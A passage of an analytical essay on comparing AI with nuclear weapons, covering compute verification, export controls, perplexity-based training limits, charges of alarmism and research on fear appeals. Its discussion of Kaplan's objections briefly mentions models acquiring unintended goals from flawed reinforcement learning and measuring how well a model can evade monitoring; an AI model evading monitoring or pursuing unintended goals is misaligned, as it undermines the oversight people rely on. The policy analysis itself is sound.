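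Chips are harder to detect in transit than uranium because they are not radioactive and border guards have no comparable way to detect them. Large data centres are easier to find because they use enormous amounts of electricity and give off heat that satellites can see. But it is difficult to tell from outside whether a data centre is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari reports that software could distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody had systematically tested it against people trying to fool it. Even that accuracy may be too low. If 10 out of 1,000 large computing jobs were secret training runs and the software was equally accurate about both kinds, it would flag nine or ten of those runs along with about 50 innocent jobs.

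Nuclear inspectors have used physics to solve similar problems. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's internal workings and agree on what it will do.

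The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that research on verification is at an early stage. Until that research matures, inspectors would probably have to monitor data centres continuously on site, or governments would have to switch the chips off. These measures would be expensive and intrusive, but they would not require new technology.

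### A threshold that moves

The amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations, is the nearest equivalent to the fixed quantities that nuclear inspectors work with. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then assess the risks and report serious incidents.

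To check such a limit, inspectors need to know how fast the chips are and how long they run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement could set its threshold as either total operations or speed. A good chip of 2022 might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, a company would need about 290,000 chip-days to reach 10^25 operations, so it could use 10,000 chips for a month or 1,000 chips for nearly ten months. A rule that covered only very large data centres would miss the slower project.

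Karim Kamel points out that such a limit would have to change as algorithms improve. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to achieve the same ability, a model that first took 10^25 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^23 four years later, about an eightieth of the limit. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that different kinds of training produce different gains for the same amount of computing. A regulator can lower the limit over time, but would then have to watch many more companies.

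### Copying the finished model

The biggest obstacle to controlling AI as uranium is controlled is that a trained model can be copied. The model is a file of numbers called weights, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs uranium, but someone who steals the weights has a finished model without paying to train it. Klyman and Piliero point out that little can be done to stop a model from spreading once a company publishes it, and that people can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further.

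Chips still matter at this stage because running a large model for many users takes a lot of them, so a thief with a small cluster could not do as much as a company with several data centres. But an attacker might need only one copy of a model that can help make a virus. Controls on chips therefore have to work before anyone publishes or steals the model, and they do little unless companies also guard the weights.

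### The case against nonproliferation

Klyman and Piliero accept that nuclear weapons and AI both need physical inputs that few countries can supply, but they object to almost everything else in the comparison. Nuclear power plants can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so a country can have the benefits without the dangerous steps. AI has no such dividing line, because a system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist design a poison. Private companies also do most AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, while governments built two.

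The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology is less clear than this suggests. Klyman and Piliero say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and extracting plutonium from used fuel have "no peaceful purpose", but France extracts plutonium to make more reactor fuel, and some research reactors have used highly enriched uranium. Röhrlich points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have involved disagreements about where the line lay. Governments drew it through years of technical and political negotiation. They could try to do the same for AI, though AI has many more uses.

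Private ownership does not rule out control either. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants around the world, because each member government must make its companies cooperate. The large number of AI developers is a more serious problem, but only a few can afford to train the most advanced models.

AI Frontiers gives more weight to how widely people use AI. Nuclear technology supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so restricting it has little effect on most people. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and strict controls could deprive hospitals, schools and businesses of its benefits. AI Frontiers also argues that models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, military and criminal purposes, and many of them are free to download. It recommends building on organisations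 that already set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also oppose nonproliferation.

These arguments are strong against trying to stop the spread of AI in general, but much weaker against limiting only the few largest projects, as OpenAI proposed in 2023. Such a limit would do little good if the main danger comes from criminals using ordinary models, but if it comes from systems more capable than any that exist today, the limit would apply to the right companies and leave almost everyone else alone.

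Klyman and Piliero would rather restrict behaviour than technology. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to keep their warships from manoeuvring dangerously near each other, without giving up any ships. A similar agreement on AI could require countries to tell one another about serious incidents or the start of large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest the same rule for AI. Such agreements are easier to reach than a ban, but they depend on governments noticing violations. A secret training run can be harder to notice than a dangerous manoeuvre at sea, because it may have no witnesses outside the company.

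### Learning from the bomb without copying its institutions

Hatz defends the analogy against critics who reject it simply because AI and nuclear technology are different. In the 43 studies she reviewed, she found three uses for it that do not require the two technologies to be very similar. First, nuclear strategy supplies concepts that writers have adapted in theories such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Second, nuclear history contains warnings. The Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that China is unlikely to accept a treaty that preserves an American lead. Third, the history makes bold ideas easier to discuss. Serious people proposed handing a whole industry to an international body in 1946, so a similar proposal for AI would have a precedent.

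The second use is the most convincing. Baruch misjudged how a rival would see an unequal offer, and an American official drafting an AI treaty could learn from that mistake whether or not chips resemble uranium. Using nuclear concepts is riskier, because a familiar name can hide a difference in how a threat would work.

Hatz's defence does make the analogy hard to criticise. If a similarity shows what to copy and a difference shows what to avoid, then almost any comparison teaches something, even one between AI and the canal system. Her review also can't show how often the nuclear comparison misleads people, because she selected studies that set out to draw lessons from it. She does show that criticising an "IAEA for AI" is not enough to dismiss the other lessons people have drawn from nuclear history.

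Röhrlich objects to treating institutions as if they had no history. She considers it too simple to say, as people often do, that the shock of Hiroshima united world leaders behind nonproliferation and that AI lacks such a shock. The first international nuclear agency took more than a decade to create, and several people involved doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading. The future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as AI's does now. Governments also adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones.

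Her account weakens common arguments on both sides, because critics of an AI agency can't assume that early nuclear diplomacy was easy, and supporters can't assume that governments could set up the equivalent of today's IAEA in a year. The IAEA's inspection methods improved largely because Iraq and North Korea exposed their weaknesses. An AI agency might not have time to learn that way if its first failure was severe.

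### Chip sales and withdrawn models

The United States already restricts the spread of AI hardware. In October 2022 it stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, and it later widened the rules. Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who called these controls the beginnings of "a de facto non-proliferation regime". Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they offer China nothing in return and have no inspectors to check where the chips go after a sale, or whether a Chinese company is renting the same chips in another country.

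In January 2026, after the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China, Dario Amodei said this was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects comparisons of his chips with atomic bombs because people everywhere use the chips for ordinary work. He argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that a ban encourages China to build its own industry.

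Amodei's comparison exaggerates the danger of selling chips to China. A buyer can't destroy a city with a chip, and China already has both nuclear weapons and advanced AI, unlike a country seeking its first bomb. Selling centrifuges to a rival would be a closer parallel. It also gives a reply to Huang's first point, since centrifuges have ordinary uses too and governments still restrict them. His second point is harder to answer. AI Frontiers agrees that export controls give other countries a reason to develop substitutes, and so delay the technology without stopping it permanently. The dispute is about how much the delay matters. Anyone who expects AI to become decisive within a few years, as Amodei does, will value a short delay much more than someone who expects decades of competition.

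On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against AI models themselves, forcing Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). Lawfare's title calls the result a de facto licensing system, which senators had discussed creating three years earlier.

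The episode shows that a government can remove a leading model from the market quickly and without a treaty. It worked because Anthropic was American and had not released the models for download. The Commerce Department could not have ordered a Chinese company to withdraw a model.

### Does AI have an equivalent of enrichment?

An inspector can measure the enrichment of uranium from a small sample, and 90 per cent enrichment means the same thing in every country. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, might play a similar part for AI. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare their models (Pachocki, 2026).

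A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. To test it, researchers look at the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A perfect predictor would score 0. Raising *e* to the power of the score gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Researchers also call the log-perplexity of a newly trained model its pretraining loss. The table uses Pachocki's figures and assumes natural logarithms.

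| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Altman and Brockman supported the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Nuclear inspection has rules for where the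 limits are and who checks them, and at least a procedure for handling violations.

There may be little time to decide. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

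Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His most serious objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

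Nobody can make a bomb from uranium enriched to 5 per cent, whatever the design, but better reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. If a limit covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents. The limit could therefore make models less safe at any given level of ability.

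Even an honest comparison between companies is difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in eight. If one model treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity is ln 8, or about 2.08. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its average per token is about 0.69, though it has predicted the word no better. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens. All the companies would also have to use the same test text, and somebody would have to keep it secret so that none of them could train on it.

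A limit on perplexity might still slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best ones overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit would at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov doubts that ratio would hold under a limit, because companies would try much harder to improve their models in other ways.

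Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as a measure and also track a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The added measures are closer to what people fear, but an inspector can't get them from a sample or a satellite photograph. The company has to run the tests itself or let outsiders run them, so Kaplan's measures depend on the kind of access for independent evaluators that Amodei had proposed in September.

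## The charge of alarmism

People who compare a technology with the atomic bomb are often called alarmist, meaning that they warn more loudly or more confidently than the evidence warrants. To prove the charge, a critic has to establish what the person said and what evidence existed at the time, then show that the warning went beyond that evidence.

A warning can fail to come true without being alarmist. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of flooding and the town stays dry, she has made no mistake, because nine in ten such forecasts should end that way. In 1960, C. P. Snow said it was certain that, without a test agreement, nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. He had no evidence for that certainty, so he would have been alarmist even if a bomb had exploded in 1965.

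A warning can be both terrifying and justified. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government in 1940 that no shelter could protect people from an atomic bomb, and they based the warning on physical calculations. Nor does a calm tone show that a warning is justified. Max Tegmark's estimate of a more than 90 per cent chance of losing control of AI is open to the charge of alarmism, however politely he puts it, because his experiments with language models don't support so high a number. The charge is much harder to make against the extinction statement of 2023, which gave no probability and asked only that governments treat the risk as a priority.

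Reassuring claims need evidence as much as alarming ones do. General Groves was complacent in thinking that the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, when the scientists in Chicago had good reasons for saying three or four.

Critics of the nuclear analogy often make general arguments and seldom examine a single warning in this way. They argue that past alarms were mostly false, that the people who give warnings benefit from them, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, or that dramatic comparisons lead to bad decisions.

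### Were past alarms mostly false?

The journalist Jason Feifer and his collaborator Louis Anslow spent years collecting old fears of new technology for Pessimists Archive, the project that judged Norbert Wiener's prophecies a failure. *Why do we keep panicking over tech?* (Feifer, 2018) gives examples. Philadelphia banned phonographs from a park because they might injure people's ears. In 1906, the composer John Philip Sousa worried that mothers would let machines sing their babies to sleep. Doctors warned that novels could drive women insane and that bicycles could displace the womb. Feifer concludes that the effect of an innovation is "almost never as bad as predicted".

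He is more careful than many people who repeat the argument, because he acknowledges that today's fears may turn out to be justified. He also points out that false alarms do damage. The warnings about novels and bicycles gave people a reason to keep women from reading and from travelling alone.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the argument more fully in "Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle" (2013). A technopanic is an intense public and political reaction to a new technology, especially to young people's use of it. Threat inflation happens when leaders stir up more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify, which is close to the definition of alarmism used here. Thierer counted talk of a digital Pearl Harbor as an example of this. He thought people usually adapt to a new technology after a difficult period,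 and that rules written during a panic would stop the experiments through which they learn to adapt.

This evidence comes from a selective collection. Pessimists Archive exists to record "technophobia and moral panics", and its supporters fund it to defend technological progress. Its collectors look for fears that now seem silly, so they leave out fears that proved correct. Such a collection shows that false alarms are common, but it can't show what share of alarms are false. Measuring that share would require listing warnings before knowing how they turned out.

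One of Feifer's own examples shows another problem. In the 1920s a dean at Princeton University complained that the car was eroding moral standards, because young people could drive somewhere other than church on Sundays. The complaint was a false alarm and sounds absurd now, but cars turned out to be extremely dangerous in a way he did not mention. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year.

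Researchers more sympathetic to warnings find fewer false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) examined 88 supposed false alarms for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They accepted only four as cases in which a government had regulated something that proved harmless. One was the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. Their standard was strict, though, because it excluded fears that led to no regulation, such as Sousa's.

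Most of Feifer's examples also concern morals, manners or the health of individuals, so they are weak evidence of how often specialists are wrong when they warn of mass death. There have been far fewer warnings of that kind, and their record is mixed. The biologists' fears about ordinary experiments with *E. coli* were unfounded, the atomic scientists were right that the bomb would spread to the Soviet Union, and researchers still disagree about nuclear winter.

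Some alarms look false only because people acted on them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases and later agreed to phase them out, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. In 2009 scientists led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the agreement and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. This case is good evidence of prevention because the warning changed what governments did and the simulation gives a separate reason to think the harm would otherwise have come.

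The millennium bug is a weaker example of a warning that prevented a disaster. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion correcting computers that might misread the year 2000, and very little went wrong. Some of the repairs were certainly necessary, but countries that spent far less, such as Italy, also had few problems. This suggests that, without the repairs, the damage would have been smaller than many people feared.

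### Forecasts of AI that were too low

Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low, whereas habitual exaggeration would have made them too high. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

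| Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2025 | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
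| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Panels of ordinary forecasters gave dates that were too late, but famous people who predicted something spectacular by a particular date were often too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks what it describes as the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026, four of the five whose date had passed had failed. Geoffrey Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are very few, and the site chose them for being loud.

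Todd's result is strong evidence against dismissing all talk of powerful AI as hype. It does much less to justify comparisons with the bomb, because nearly all the forecasts he scored were about what a system can do. A forecast of harm also depends on somebody misusing the system or losing control of it, the defences failing, and the failure affecting a lot of people.

Radiology shows that AI can become much more capable without having an equally large effect on jobs. Programs have become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still have trouble finding enough radiologists, partly because reading scans is only one part of the job. Todd himself points out that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. He and most forecasters had expected this, although they underestimated the technology itself.

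Still, a forecast of harm usually depends on a forecast of capability. The AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, for example, thought a catastrophe much more likely if progress is fast. Someone who trusts those experts should therefore worry somewhat more after learning that progress has been faster than expected. Todd's result is also a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' very low estimates of extinction risk, to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress. Neither adjustment is nearly enough to justify predicting that disaster will happen.

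### Do people who warn gain by it?

In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's distinction between Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported the American ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's view, the Baptists of AI were people who sincerely feared it, and the bootleggers were company heads who stood to profit if government licences protected them from competitors. He added that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to worry about AI is probably a bootlegger too.

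In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on a company's hype and spreads it further. The critic accepts the company's claim that its product will transform the world, but presents the transformation as a threat. Both get attention without having checked whether the product works. On this view, a comparison with the atomic bomb can serve as a kind of advertisement, because it attributes more power to the product than a marketing department would dare to claim.

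European competitors had been making a similar charge before the arguments of September 2026. That June, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, accused his American rivals of "marketing of fear", according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). After Dario Amodei called for slower development, Mistral said that some companies were using the moment to strengthen their market position, as Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reported. The next day the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that a slowdown would let the leading companies keep first place by holding back everyone behind them, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel*. He wanted France and Europe to speed up instead, so that they could control any risks, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Η επιβράδυνση της ΤΝ εξυπηρετεί συμφέροντα μεγάλων αμερικανικών εταιρειών* (2026).

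The suspicion is reasonable. A company in the lead may well benefit from rules that everyone has to follow, and a company that sells AI has a reason to make AI sound powerful. But the accusers also have interests, so having an interest isn't enough to prove either side wrong. Mistral competes with the companies it criticised, and the French state investment bank has put money into Mistral. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups.

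A speaker's self-interest affects how much listeners should learn from the mere fact that he issued a warning. If a company would call its product dangerous whether or not it was, its warning is worthless as evidence, and listeners should neither raise nor lower their earlier estimate of the danger. If the company publishes an experiment that outsiders can repeat, its motives hardly matter, because the outsiders can check the result.

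Many of the people who warn about AI do not work for an AI company. Teknisk Ukeblad, a Norwegian engineering magazine, lists Yoshua Bengio, who leads a non-profit organisation; Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley; and Hinton, who left Google in 2023. As critics can point out, such people still gain attention, invitations and research money, but so does almost any expert who speaks in public, and Hinton gave up a well-paid job to do it.

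In November 2026, as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement of 2023, announced a new statement criticising the company in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". The accusation about lobbying is close to Lescure's complaint, but this time it came from people who think the danger is real.

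Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted how varied the signatories were. They included Tegmark and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who both fear extinction, but also Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of stories about AI destroying humanity. Because the signatories disagree about whether AI is dangerous, their statement is not evidence that it is. A long list of names also does not prove the accusation against Anthropic. Some of the signatories have interests of their own. Verdon runs a company that makes AI hardware, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised Musk's company xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals.

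The episode is evidence against the idea that warnings about AI are a marketing campaign by the leading companies. Hendrycks and Tegmark attacked Anthropic shortly before a share sale, which could not have benefited the company. The episode also shows that a person can accept Andreessen's description of a company as a bootlegger and still think the Baptists are right.

Self-interest probably explains the remedies people propose better than the dangers they describe. An executive can sincerely fear AI and still prefer the precaution that suits his company. Xinhua's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026) reports two objections of this sort. Ben Brooks, of the German start-up Black Forest Labs, said that artificial thresholds separating large companies from newcomers would discourage innovation. Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that it is not real regulation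 if a few companies define dangerous AI and choose their own inspectors. Kersting's objection is stronger, and it would hold even if every executive involved had good motives. Brooks's depends on where the threshold is, because a limit that applied only to the very largest training runs would mostly burden the companies asking for it.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which criticises the editorial, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the linguist Emily Bender made a harsher charge to the BBC in 2026, saying that companies use scenarios of catastrophe to draw attention away from problems they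 are already causing. The present harms that critics cite usually include biased decisions about jobs and loans, false information, surveillance and lost work.

A British House of Lords committee took a middle position. It thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but it did not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* discusses the committee's view and adds that neither side of this argument pays enough attention to poorer countries. In Kenya, for example, disinformation campaigns had already done damage before the current language models existed.

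Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about an AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data. They showed some participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. All participants then said how worried they were about various dangers.

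Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms such as bias and disinformation. That concern should have fallen if attention to catastrophe crowded out other worries. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes drew the modest conclusion that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

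This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the charge. The sample was large, and the effect on fears of catastrophe shows that participants had noticed the headlines. But the experiments measured what individuals felt just after reading a few headlines. A person can easily take on another worry, while a minister, a newspaper or a charity has limited time or money to divide among problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point, discussing the experiments alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented harms. It treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

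The evidence is mixed on whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI already does. The British government devoted its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 mainly to the most advanced models and the catastrophes they might cause. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and experts complained in an open letter that the summit had left out the people whom AI was already affecting. Seats and time at the two-day meeting were limited, so this is a plausible case of crowding out. But an executive order that President Joe Biden signed two days before the summit dealt with both concerns. It required developers of very large models to report their safety tests to the government and told agencies to act on discrimination in housing and the courts.

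Dealing with a present harm can also distract people from a possible future one. The test ban of 1963 dealt with fallout, and the public then lost interest in nuclear war.

A warning that distracted everyone could still be true. How much attention a danger deserves depends on how large and how likely it is and on whether attention helps, and none of these depends on what else is in the news.

### Do dramatic comparisons lead to bad decisions?

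*Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, is the most thorough study of how comparisons affect decision-makers. Khong asked why the United States sent an army to Vietnam in 1965. He read records of private meetings and interviewed former officials, because a politician may use an analogy in a speech only to justify a decision he has already made.

Khong found that officials reasoned with analogies in private too. They mentioned Munich, where Britain and France had given in to Hitler in 1938, but Korea was the most influential. American troops had saved South Korea from an invasion by the communist north, but China had entered the war after they advanced towards its border in late 1950. According to Khong, the Korean analogy explains both why President Lyndon Johnson intervened in Vietnam and how. It made the stakes seem high, success seem likely and provoking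 China seem dangerous. Johnson therefore rejected the heaviest bombing that his generals proposed and increased the pressure in stages.

In October 1964 George Ball, a senior official, attacked the comparison between Vietnam and Korea. He argued that South Korea had a stable government, an army willing to fight and the support of the United Nations, and that its enemy had invaded openly across a border. South Vietnam had a string of weak governments and was fighting guerrillas. Ball preferred a comparison with the French, who had lost their own war in Vietnam in 1954. In Bartha's terms he was pointing out critical differences, and he was right about most of them. His colleagues listened, but responded with reasons why the United States was different from France.

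Khong can't show that Johnson would have stayed out of Vietnam if nobody had mentioned Korea. Johnson also feared what his opponents at home would say if he lost a country to communism. But Khong's account explains details of the decision that a general fear of communism doesn't, such as the caution about China.

A dramatic comparison doesn't always push leaders towards war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites without warning. His brother Robert objected that this would be another Pearl Harbor, with America in the role of Japan. The comparison helped turn the group towards a naval blockade, which left time to negotiate. Officials did the damage in 1965 by not looking hard enough for differences, a mistake they could have made just as easily with a dull comparison.

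*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults that tested how messages about an AI arms race affect the public. Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned people to read one of three short texts or none. The first, a nationalist text, argued that America had to stay ahead of China and quoted a leaked memo that likened China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The second warned that a race could lead both countries to use military systems they did not understand, causing catastrophic accidents, and quoted Musk on a third world war. The third appealed to common humanity.

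Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made a race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantage. Most of the texts had very little effect on their answers, but the warning about catastrophe lowered agreement with more military investment.

The text that mentioned the Manhattan Project did not make people noticeably keener to race, and the most frightening text made them less keen. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that talk of a race will create one, though that worry is mostly about governments. A paragraph in a survey is also very brief exposure, and people who hear for years that a rival is ahead may respond differently. The result also suggests that two dramatic messages about the same technology can have different effects, depending on whether they present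 the rival or the race as the threat.

Psychologists have long studied frightening messages, mostly in health campaigns. In "Appealing to Fear" (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, a fear appeal moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the direction it recommended. The effect was modest, at 0.29 standard deviations, which means that someone who had seen the message would be closer to its recommendation than someone who had not about 58 per cent of the time. Messages that also told people what they could do about the danger worked about twice as well as those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

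This counts against the common belief that frightening people only makes them give up. But most of the messages were about things a person can do alone, such as stopping smoking or having a medical test. A reader who learns that AI may be as dangerous as the bomb has no such step to take. The atomic scientists had the same difficulty in 1946, when they frightened people and then proposed world government, which no one could bring about alone.

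Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want more public involvement in AI policy, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting action because people are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth and see no connection between the warnings and their own lives. They think messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. They were looking for messages that mobilise people, not judging which danger is greater. Their argument fits Hoes and Gilardi's findings on which harms worry people most.

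All this research on persuasion has a more basic limit. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as effective if people moved towards what it recommended, whether or not the recommendation was wise. That distinction hardly matters for a campaign against smoking, but it matters a great deal for a comparison with the atomic bomb, because people have used the bomb to argue for policies as different as licences, treaties, bans, secrecy and crash programmes.

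### What naming the bomb adds to a calculation

Whether a precaution is worth its price depends on three quantities. Call the cost of the precaution *C* and the loss it is meant to prevent *L*. Suppose that the precaution lowers the probability of the loss by an amount *d*. On average it saves *d* × *L*, so it pays for itself if *d* × *L* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

*d* > *C*/*L*

The table applies this to a precaution that costs $10 billion. The losses are round figures and count only money.

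| Loss to prevent | *L* | Fall in probability needed (*C*/*L*) |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack like NotPetya | $10 billion | 100 percentage points |
| A pandemic like Covid-19 | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| A war that destroys most of a year's world output | $100 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |

The precaution could at best break even against another NotPetya, and only if the attack were otherwise certain. Against something on the scale of a nuclear war, it would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability by more than one in ten thousand. *Big bang, low bar* therefore argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Few people, for example, would board an aeroplane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. In later work, Thierer accepted strict precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm, but only if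 the harm was also highly probable. By this calculation, that condition is much too demanding.

Saying that a technology is like the atomic bomb moves it to the bottom row of the table. This is legitimate if the technology could do that much harm, but it changes only *L*. The three precautions below all guard against a loss of $100 trillion, and each again costs $10 billion.

| Probability of the loss without the precaution | Share of the risk removed | Fall in probability | Average saving | Worth $10 billion? |
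|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | A tenth | 0.1 percentage points | $100 billion | Yes |
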